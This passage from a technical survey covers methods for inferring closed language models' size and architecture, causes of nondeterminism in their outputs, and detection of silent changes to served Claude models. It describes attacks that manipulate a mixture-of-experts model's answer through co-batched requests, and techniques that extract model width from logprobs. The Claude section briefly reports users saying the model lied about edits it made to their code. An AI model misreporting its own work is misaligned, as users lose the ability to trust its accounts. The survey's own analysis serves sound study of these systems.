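Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. As they gave the agent more experience, the average error for goals with a depth setting of 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The agent planned with an explicit model of the environment, so the experiment shows that the method can recover such a model from choices, but it doesn't test an agent built without one.

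The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about the environment, but not that any part of the agent predicts what will happen next. A huge but finite table with an action for every history and goal would satisfy the assumptions, and the same bets would recover the probability of 0.7 from it, even though an agent using the table would only look up actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

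No real agent could store the whole table in the example, because the number of entries grows too quickly with the length of the goals. A compact agent could answer the bets about the door by storing the number at which it should switch, but that number is roughly the probability itself. This makes an internal model more plausible in a capable agent, but the argument depends on a limit to the agent's size, which isn't part of the theorem.

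Later work often cites the result in its strong form. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents it as proof that general-purpose agents must have learned a world model. This is correct if "world model" means transition probabilities that someone could recover from the policy, but the result doesn't show that the agent has a separate component for simulating its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to settings closer to those of real agents.

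The bets require only the agent's choices, so a researcher could run them through an API. But applying the theorem to a commercial model also requires evidence that the model meets the assumption about success, and success on a few familiar tasks would not be enough. To know δ, a researcher has to compare the agent's success rate with the best possible one, which usually requires already knowing the environment's probabilities.

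The theorem doesn't conflict with the taxi study, because the taxi models accept only a single destination and often fail after detours. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may learn an accurate model and still act badly, for instance because it plans poorly. Their method could then miss knowledge that a probe would find. The random-walk taxi model appears to be such a case, though its errors come mainly from losing track of its position rather than from poor planning.

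## Estimates of GPT-5.5's parameter count

A model's answers give some idea of how much it knows, and researchers have used this to estimate its parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship in spring 2026, had 9.7 trillion parameters. OpenAI had not disclosed the number, and the estimate spread quickly online. Two outside researchers then reanalyzed the same data and got about 1.5 trillion. Li replied with estimates from about 2 to 10 trillion, depending on the settings.

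### From rare facts to parameters

Li's method relies on facts that a model can't work out and therefore has to store. One example is the year the town of Eliot in York County, Maine, was founded, which is 1810. If about 500 different years are plausible answers, picking the right one takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits of information. Earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, so this date takes up between two and five parameters.

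We can infer very little about a large model from this limit alone. At nine bits each, the answers to Li's 1,400 questions would fit into about 6,300 parameters. Li instead treats the questions as a sample of everything a model has memorised, and uses models of known size to convert scores into parameter counts.

The questions form seven tiers of 200. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Many of the harder questions ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li tested six models of increasing strength on the questions and put each question in the tier of the weakest model that could answer it, or in the top tier if none could. Another language model graded the answers.

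Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of open-weight models:

A = α · log₁₀ N + β

A is the average score over the seven tiers and N is the number of parameters in billions. For a mixture of experts, N includes all the experts, because total parameters predicted the scores better than active ones did. In the revised paper, α is 0.159 and β is 0.242, based on 93 models. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, averaged over the tiers, which gives

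log₁₀ N = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67

or about 4,700 billion parameters. The logarithm magnifies small differences in score. One percentage point changes the estimate by 16%, and ten points change it by a factor of more than four.

### How the scoring changed the result

The first version used different scoring, with one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and minus one for a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9% under these rules. The line fitted to 89 open-weight models explained 91.7% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.917). The estimate for GPT-5.5 from this line was 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

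The outside researchers, whose check Li acknowledges in the revised paper, found that the code didn't match the text. Small models often guess wrongly on hard questions, so their scores on the hard tiers can be negative. In the text, these scores stayed negative, but the code set them to zero. This raised the small models' averages and flattened the line, which increased the number of parameters needed to reach GPT-5.5's score.

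They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because several people or places share a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They didn't consider this figure reliable either, and took the size of the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to its settings.

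Li's reply covered twelve combinations of settings, with estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative. It also shows what other rules would have given on the corrected questions:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | R² | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
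|---|---|---|---|
| none | cannot occur | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.25 | raised to zero | 0.936 | 4.1 trillion |
| 0.25 | kept | 0.931 | 3.0 trillion |
| 0.5 | raised to zero | 0.935 | 4.6 trillion |
| 0.5 | kept | 0.905 | 2.2 trillion |
| 1 | raised to zero | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 | kept | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | kept | 0.723 | 0.97 trillion |

The fit to open models doesn't show which rule to use, because the first and fifth rows have almost the same R² but one estimate is more than twice the other. The sixth row uses the first version's rules but gives only half of the original 9.7 trillion, so the changes to the questions and the set of models also had a large effect.

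Li chose not to penalize wrong answers because researchers could tune a penalty to get the result they wanted. The reason is sensible, but the choice makes cautious models look small, since declining to answer counts the same as being wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The formula converts these scores to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. On the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. Li attributes most of the gap to refusals and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

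The revised paper is more cautious in other ways. It gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters and warns that the uncertainty above 1 trillion is wider than its standard interval suggests. It also describes the estimates as "effective knowledge capacity", which may differ from the actual parameter count. But its main table still lists GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion.

Some of Li's findings held up in the outside check, including two that matter for estimating size. Larger open models recall more rare facts, although the relationship was looser after the corrections. Newer open models recall no more of them than older models of the same size. Across 96 models released between September 2023 and April 2026, the rare-fact score at a given size changed by −0.1 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The score at a given size on GPQA Diamond, a test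 of scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. Rare facts are therefore a much better guide to size than reasoning tests, which would make newer models look larger than they are.

### Lower bounds from famous books

A second method, from May 2026, tests models on texts that nearly all of them have seen, rather than on obscure facts. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models short fragments of 37 works, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*, and asked for the next word. For example, the next word after "be or not to be that is the" is "question". Larger models tend to get more of these words right.

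Nikolić used fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens, and also measured how much better each model did on the famous texts than on four obscure ones. This gave 444 numbers per model. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduced them to a single score z, the weighted sum that best separates the models. For 19 dense models, which have no separate experts, the fitted curve was

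N = 41.18 · e^(0.62z)

with N again in billions. Its R² was 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two, so half the estimate serves as a lower bound. A statistical test provides another lower bound, the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats. Nikolić reports whichever bound is higher.

The method assumes that all developers trained on the famous texts to a similar extent. Nikolić's evidence is that models largely agree on which texts are easiest, with an average rank correlation of 0.906. But they would also agree if one developer had trained on every book twice as often as another, and that developer's models would then look larger. The method also works only if users can turn reasoning off and the provider hasn't trained the model to suppress famous texts.

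Nikolić then tried the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models and reports that every lower bound was valid, at between 11% and 86% of the true size. The bound for WizardLM-2 8x22B is doubtful. The paper gives a lower bound of 151 billion parameters and lists the true size as 176 billion, which is 8 times 22 billion. Multiplying this way overstates the size because the experts share the other parts of the network. WizardLM-2 8x22B is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion parameters, and if that figure is right, the bound is too high.

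Nikolić didn't test GPT-5.5. The lower bound for GPT-5.4 was 111 billion parameters, and the highest lower bound for any closed model was 433 billion, for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures don't conflict with Li's, since a model with at least 111 billion parameters can have several trillion.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all received the same lower bound of 111 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped increasing the size of its models, as Nikolić interprets it. All three bounds came from the comparison with dense models, and 111 billion is the size of one of those models. The next two sizes on the list are 124 and 405 billion, so closed models of quite different sizes can get the same bound. Because these are lower bounds, they also can't show that any of the three models is small.

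### Width and response time

In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, a method that doesn't depend on a model's knowledge. Like the 2024 attacks, it first estimates the model's width from logprobs, but it doesn't use logit bias and uses only one logprob per request, the one for the token the model generates.

The rank argument requires logprobs for the same tokens on every prompt, but the model samples its tokens at random. The researchers therefore look for prompts that make almost any next token possible, such as strings of emoji, Braille, Hebrew letters and mathematical symbols. They raise the temperature to 2, send each prompt many times, and keep the tokens that appear at least once for every prompt they use. The logprobs of these tokens form a complete matrix, and its rank approximates the model's width.

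This takes an enormous number of requests. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the researchers' theorem requires about 3.7 billion requests for a 95% chance of collecting enough shared tokens, even if every token were equally likely after every prompt. In practice, they needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost more than $2 million, compared with at most $800 per model for the widths that OpenAI confirmed in 2024.

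The results are also less accurate. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. For mixture-of-experts models, the average error was 9%.

NightVision then estimates the number of layers L from the width d and the response time for long prompts. Since this time grows with L · d, a width estimate that is 23% too high makes the estimate of L 19% too low. The number of parameters grows with L · d², so its estimate is 23% too high. This error is in addition to the average error of about 53% that remains even with an accurate width.

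The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters. A model with 1 trillion would be about 33 times as large, and one with 10 trillion more than 300 times as large. Mixture-of-experts models pose a further problem because the timing formula has no term for the number of experts. Two models that use the same number of experts per token do the same amount of arithmetic, even if one has four times as many experts in total.

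### Price and speed

Before these methods, people usually estimated a model's size from what its provider charges and how fast the model generates text. To produce a token, a server has to read the active weights from memory. If its chips can read 20 terabytes a second and a user receives 100 tokens a second, the server can read at most 200 gigabytes per token. That is enough for 200 billion active parameters stored in 8 bits each, or 400 billion in 4 bits.

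An outsider can measure the speed but has to guess the hardware and the number of bits per weight. The server may also produce several tokens each time it reads the weights, for example by having a small model draft them and the large one check them together. The model could then have more active parameters than the calculated maximum. Estimates based on price also require guessing the provider's profit margin and how many customers share each server. Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more.

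That is no worse than the uncertainty in Li's method, and the two methods make different assumptions, so agreement between them would be useful evidence. But speed and price mostly reflect active parameters, so the total could be much higher, as with the 2024 guess about gpt-3.5-turbo.

### From known models to closed ones

The best test of these methods would be a model whose size was published only after someone had estimated it. MiMo-V2-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, comes close to this. Li's revised paper gives no size for it, while Nikolić lists it at 1 trillion parameters. Its score of 63.5% on Li's questions corresponds to about 300 billion, which is too low by a factor of 3.4 and just outside the 90% interval. Nikolić's lower bound of 111 billion is correct but far below the true size.

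The estimates for some open models are further off. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score corresponds to 1.5 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but with the same weights its score corresponds to 2.2 trillion when it reasons before answering and 181 billion when it doesn't. GPT-5.5 would have about 0.9 trillion parameters if it were as far above the line as DeepSeek V4 Flash, and about 16 trillion if it were as far below as MiMo-V2-Pro.

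The fit can have errors this large and still reach an R² of 0.91 because Li's models differ so much in size. The largest has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a line that reliably separates tiny models from huge ones will have a high R² even if its estimates are typically off by a factor of two. If the models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.5 and 2 trillion parameters, the same scatter would give an R² of only about 0.24.

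Li also excluded some open models from the first fit because they refused too often or later training had damaged their recall. This is reasonable for finding the usual relationship. But nobody can tell whether a closed model should be excluded for the same reasons, and the published error rates don't account for that possibility.

GPT-5.5 also scored above every open model used to fit the line, the best of which reached 77.3%. The top of the calibration range includes only two model sizes, about 1 and 1.6 trillion parameters. There is little reason to expect the line to stay straight beyond that range, because each tier's score rises with size and then levels off near 100%. GPT-5.5 already scored at least 95% on five of the seven tiers, so any further increase has to come almost entirely from the top two, where open models provide the least evidence about how scores grow with size.

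More large open models would help with this, but not with the differences between developers. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 on more text about obscure subjects, or repeated that text more often, so that the model stored more facts per parameter. A hidden search tool would also raise the score, though Li considers this unlikely because no model got more than about 28% on the hardest tier. GPT-5.5 did answer more of these questions correctly than any open model in the comparison. It is reasonable to guess from this that GPT-5.5 has more than 1 trillion parameters, but only if OpenAI's training stores about as many facts per parameter as other developers' training does.

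## GPT-4's varying answers and the claim about expert routing

An outsider who wants to estimate a model's total size from its speed has to know whether the model is a mixture of experts. In August 2023 the developer Sherman Chann argued that this design explained why GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, often gave different answers to the same request at a temperature of zero. At that setting the server picks the most probable token every time, so a repeated request should always get the same answer. Chann argued that the answers varied because different customers' requests compete for the same experts. Later experiments found similar variation in models that have no experts.

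### Competition for places

Chann took the idea from a new Google DeepMind paper on image models, Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*. The argument has four steps:

1. A server processes many requests together, in a batch.
2. Each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from the batch.
3. If too many tokens choose the same expert, the server drops the excess, and those tokens skip that expert.
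4. Which tokens lose their place depends on the other requests, so the same prompt can produce different logits.

*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) gives a common formula for the limit. With N tokens in the batch, E experts and k experts per token, each expert has

B = round(C · k · N / E)

places, where C is a margin that the developer chooses. For 96 tokens, eight experts, two experts per token and C = 1, each expert has 24 places. If 30 tokens choose the same expert, six of them miss out. A dropped token's hidden state passes to the next layer without that expert's contribution, and attention can then carry the difference to other tokens in the same request. As Puigcerver and colleagues put it, such a model is deterministic only for a whole batch, not for a single sequence.

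Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that other requests in the same batch can change a model's answer. They used Mixtral 8x7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, and the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". The model gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The researchers put the prompt last in a batch with seven other requests and searched for request contents that would fill the experts' places. When one token of the prompt lost its place at an expert, "1" became the most likely answer.

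But Mixtral sets no limit by default, and the attack failed until the researchers added a limit of 38 places for 96 tokens. It also failed when they put the prompt first in the batch or set C to 2 or more. Tokens therefore compete for places only when a mixture of experts is run in a particular way, and Chann had no direct evidence that OpenAI ran GPT-4 that way.

### Chann's counts

To support the explanation, Chann sent the same prompt 30 times to each of six OpenAI models at temperature zero and counted the distinct answers. The table gives the average of three such trials.

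| Model | Distinct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | 2.0 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 1.0 |
| davinci | 1.0 |

According to Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), a summary of the post, Chann rejected bugs and inaccurate floating-point arithmetic as the cause. Chann also speculated that GPT-3.5 Turbo might be a mixture of experts.

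When someone at a developer round table asked OpenAI staff about the variation, they said that they were confused too, and suggested bugs or non-determinism in optimised floating-point calculations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this reply in *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?* and noted that a user had raised the same question about Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, in 2021. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set* listed expert routing and floating-point arithmetic as the two most convincing theories.

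The routing theory can't explain one result already in the table, which is that text-davinci-001 gave two different answers. That model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which is a dense model, so it had no experts to compete. The two models that never varied are only weak evidence for the theory, because their answers had deteriorated into repeated loops. Inside a loop the next token is nearly certain, so a small disturbance won't change it.

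### How the batch size changes the arithmetic

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the 16-bit format described earlier, the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up:

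(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 → 1.0078

Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down:

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1

Every logit is the result of many thousands of such additions. If a server repeats exactly the same batch, it gets exactly the same numbers. He's post argues that a common explanation for varying results, that a graphics processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish, doesn't apply when a language model generates text.

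The batch size changes. With many requests, each core can compute a whole sum. With few requests, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split one long sum between several cores and then add the partial sums. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the last digits of the logits. Customers can't see how busy the server is, so the change looks random to them.

To test this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, versions of the basic operations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It tested Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model. At temperature zero, 1,000 requests with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each for 1,000 tokens, gave 80 distinct completions. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with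 "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. The model still routed tokens to experts, so routing alone doesn't make answers vary. Fixing the order of the additions would not have stopped variation caused by requests competing for places in the experts. This settles the cause for that model on that server, but it doesn't rule out competition on OpenAI's servers in 2023, which may have limited how many tokens each expert could take.

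### The same variation in dense models

Dense models can give varying answers too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of Qwen3-8B, a dense model, with 50 trials each. The number of distinct outputs ranged from 1 to 18 with ordinary kernels, depending on the test and the software, and was always 1 with batch-invariant kernels.

Yuan and colleagues ran four dense models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on different numbers and types of processors and with different batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of one reasoning model on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with zero in FP32, which rounds much more finely. At the point where two answers to the same question diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while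 in the other it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

Chann's better argument is that GPT-4 varied more than the other models. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities shifted in four models from different companies and found shifts of similar size in all of them. The shifts were largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. They concluded that when one model's text varies more than another's, the likely cause is lower certainty about its next tokens or longer answers. All four models were dense, so the study doesn't show whether probabilities in a mixture of experts would shift by the same amount.

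Small differences in how often tokens change greatly affect the number of distinct answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the top tokens of a small dense Qwen model when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. In FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, the top token changed at 45 of 32,640 positions, or 0.14%. In BF16, it changed at 320, or 0.98%. If changes occurred independently at these rates, 13% of 100-token answers would contain at least one change in FP16 and 63% in BF16. The weights and architecture are the same in both formats. A count like Chann's could therefore differ between two models because of their number formats, confidence or answer lengths.

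Routing could still add to the variation by amplifying rounding differences. A router also picks the experts with the highest scores, and *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that small, meaningless noise can change its choice. A rounding difference might therefore send a token to a different expert, which would change the logits more than rounding alone. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this effect too, so the Qwen3-235B experiment can't show how much of the variation it caused. If the effect is large, mixtures of experts would vary more than dense models, and Chann would have been partly right about GPT-4, but for a different reason.

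### An output pattern that would separate the explanations

Counting distinct answers can't distinguish competition from rounding, because both produce more than one. Logprobs are more useful because they show how far ahead the top token was. In an FP16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the top token changed 62 times, always where its logit was less than 0.05 above the runner-up's. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the software switches between a few fixed orders of addition. Rounding should therefore shift logprobs slightly, often by the same few amounts, and change the top token only in a near-tie.

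A token that loses its place at an expert misses part of the computation, which can cause a much larger shift. Whether this happens also depends on the content of the other requests, because requests about similar subjects tend to use the same experts.

| Mechanism | Effect of the other requests' content, if their number and lengths stay the same | Change in the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in a dense model | None expected | Small |
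| Rounding in a mixture of experts | Possible, because content determines how many tokens each expert processes | Small, unless the router changes its choice |
| Competition for limited places | Strong when the requests need the same experts | Sometimes large, even where the model was confident |

The strongest evidence for competition would be large shifts at tokens that are far from a tie, appearing only when the other requests need the same experts. A researcher could look for this by sending a test prompt together with many other requests, keeping their number and lengths fixed, and switching their subjects between ones close to the prompt's and ones far from it. If only the number of requests mattered, and the shifts were small, rounding would be the better explanation.

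What counts as a large shift depends on the number format. In the Mixtral demonstration, the logit for "2" started about 0.26 above the logit for "1", five times the largest gap that rounding overcame in the FP16 test. But shifts in BF16 are about eight times as large as in FP16, so rounding could occasionally close such a gap. A token with 99% probability is a better test, because its logit is at least 4.6 above the runner-up's.

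The experiment is harder on a public API because the test prompt may never share a batch with the researcher's other requests, in which case a negative result would show little. Providers may also send identical requests to different machines or versions of a model, which would add variation. AI Singapore's *Avoidable and Unavoidable Randomness in GPT-4o* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's token probabilities differ between identical calls. The test would start from such data, but without control over the other requests, the data are consistent with every row of the table.

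### Other evidence about GPT-4

GPT-4 may well be a mixture of experts. A month before Chann's post, Patel and Wong (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that it was one. They write for SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip and AI industries. OpenAI was keeping the architecture secret, so this evidence is only as good as their information.

GPT-4's varying answers add very little evidence beyond the report that it is a mixture of experts. Suppose someone who had read that report thought GPT-4 was four times as likely to be a mixture of experts as a dense model. Ordinary servers produce some variation with either design, so seeing its answers vary should leave those odds at about four to one. The larger number of distinct answers could change the odds slightly, but only with evidence that mixtures of experts vary more than dense models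 when confidence, answer length and number format are similar.

Chann's explanation also assumed that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. The explanation might be right if that assumption is true, but it can't be independent evidence for the assumption. The inference about GPT-3.5 Turbo was weaker still, because it relied on variation in the outputs to identify the architecture, without a comparable report about that model.

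### Whose routing a substitute model measures

Some recent work uses expert routing as a fingerprint. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) counts how often each expert processes a prompt's tokens and divides each count by the layer's total. For a model with 16 layers of 64 experts, this gives a signature of 1,024 numbers. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) shows that an attacker who hasn't seen the training data can recover the signature that fine-tuning leaves in a model. Both methods need the model's routing data, which APIs don't return.

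Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, propose Shadow-MoE, a method that uses text alone to detect distillation, the training of a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". They argue that distillation passes on the teacher's "structural habits", including its routing patterns.

They collected answers to 280 prompts from the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and trained a smaller mixture-of-experts model, Moonlight-16B-A3B, to imitate them. They recorded how often Moonlight used each expert in its last expert layer for each subject, and which of those experts it used together. They then compared these patterns with those of possible students. Because the numbering of experts is arbitrary, they matched up the experts in whatever order gave the closest fit.

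The students were copies of OLMoE-1B-7B, another small mixture of experts. For each of nine datasets, the researchers trained one copy with distillation and one without, and the method had to identify the distilled one. With access to the students' own routing, it was right for eight of the nine pairs; the reported accuracy of 94% is an average over four groups of datasets. When the researchers replaced each student with a Moonlight imitation too, the method was right for all nine. A rival method that uses only patterns in the text averaged 88%, or seven of the nine pairs. With so few pairs, these differences don't show which method is better.

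The routing in the teacher's signature is Moonlight's. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts in each expert layer and uses eight of them per token, while Moonlight has 64 and uses six. If M is the original Moonlight model, D the prompts and the teacher's answers, A the training procedure and R the reading of the routing, then

signature = R(A(M, D))

The teacher affects this formula only through the text in D, so two teachers that produced the same answers would get the same signature, even if one was a mixture of experts and the other was dense. Li and colleagues also intend the method for dense models, which have no expert routing to recover.

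The method can still be useful for detecting distillation. A student trained on a teacher's answers will tend to write like the teacher, and Moonlight's routing may be a sensitive measure of the resemblance. That would also explain why the results improved when Moonlight stood in for both teacher and student, since the comparison was then between two copies of one model trained on different texts. But the results don't show that the teacher's routing passed to the student. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so the researchers could have checked whether subjects that share experts in Moonlight also share them in DeepSeek-R1. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as a black box and report no such comparison.

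## Detecting that a served model has changed

In late August 2025, many developers began to complain that Claude had become worse at writing code. *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that one Reddit user called it "significantly dumber" and others said that it lied about its changes to their code. Anthropic confirmed in September that quality had dropped, but the causes it gave weren't the ones users had proposed. Such complaints can be wrong, because an unchanged model can answer the same request well one day and badly the next. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) notes that they often turn out to be unfounded.

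### Three faults behind the 2025 complaints

Users suspected that Anthropic had quietly switched to another, perhaps smaller, model, was serving a quantised version (one with its weights compressed to fewer bits), or was throttling Claude to save computing power. Sceptics blamed long conversations and the growing complexity of users' own code. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) instead described three faults in the systems that run the models.

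| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August |
| Corrupted output, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
| Most probable token sometimes discarded | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not given |

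The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August sent many more requests to them. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once would probably reach it again with the next message. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, while on Amazon's cloud platform the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%. Customers could therefore accurately report opposite experiences.

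The third fault involved an approximate method that the servers used to find the most probable tokens faster. A compiler bug sometimes made this method drop the most probable token.

All of these explanations, including the ones users proposed, could explain broken code in the model's answers. If Anthropic had served a compressed model to some customers, that would also have explained why only some of them complained. The Thai characters were more informative because a working model of any size rarely puts them in an English answer. They suggested a problem in how the servers computed or chose tokens, but only one of the three faults produced them.

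Outsiders still depend on Anthropic for most of this account, except for the compiler bug, for which the company published code. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) described that code as a way to reproduce the bug rather than a proper test.

Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the drop, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A drop is also hard to detect when only a small share of requests is misrouted. Suppose a model passes 80% of test tasks and every misrouted request fails. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the pass rate falls to 79.4%, and a tester would need about 62,000 results from before the change and as many from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 16% are misrouted, the pass rate falls to 67.2%, and about 180 results from each period are enough.

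### New complaints in 2026

The next wave, in spring 2026, was about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and concluded that since February Claude had been reasoning less, giving up earlier and reading fewer files before editing them. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) reports her analysis and the replies to it.

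Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code's default reasoning effort was medium instead of high.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. In one evaluation, scores fell by 3%.

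Anthropic said that the API was unaffected. If so, a researcher who monitored the API would have found no change while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

None of the three changes explains a decline that began in February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, pointed to two earlier ones. On 9 February, Opus 4.6 began adjusting how much it reasoned, and another update hid the reasoning from the interface. The first change might have made Claude read fewer files. Hiding the reasoning wouldn't have done that, but it could have misled anyone who measured the reasoning's length.

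Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that many users suspected Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic said it had lowered the default effort because users complained about delays and heavy token use. Lower effort also saves computing power, so the outputs would look the same under either motive.

Some of the evidence was bad. A widely shared post said that Opus 4.6's accuracy on a test called BridgeBench had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, but the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score went from 87.6% to 85.4%.

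Two months later, Anthropic did reduce a model's performance on purpose and without telling users when it happened. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a limit on prompts about building highly capable AI. The system card Anthropic published with the model listed the methods, including changing the prompt and adding "steering vectors" to the model's activations. AI researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it backed down (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By 11 June it had made the safeguards visible, according to an update to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). A test that used only prompts on other subjects would have missed this limit.

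Other safeguards diverted some Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a benchmark score could combine results from two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives pass rates on a test called Agents' Last Exam: 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on diverted tasks, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average, about 15% of the tasks were diverted.

### A two-sample test

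A better way to establish a change is to collect outputs from two periods and run a two-sample test, which checks whether one distribution could plausibly have produced both sets. The second set can instead come from a trusted copy of the model.

Chauvin and colleagues apply such a test to logprobs. They send the same very short prompt many times and average each token's logprob in each period. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two periods over all the tokens. Here is an invented example with four requests on each of two days:

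| Token | Monday | Average | Tuesday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | −1.02, −1.00, −1.01, −1.03 | −1.015 | −1.05, −1.07, −1.04, −1.06 | −1.055 |
| "The" | −2.31, −2.30, −2.32, −2.31 | −2.310 | −2.28, −2.29, −2.27, −2.28 | −2.280 |

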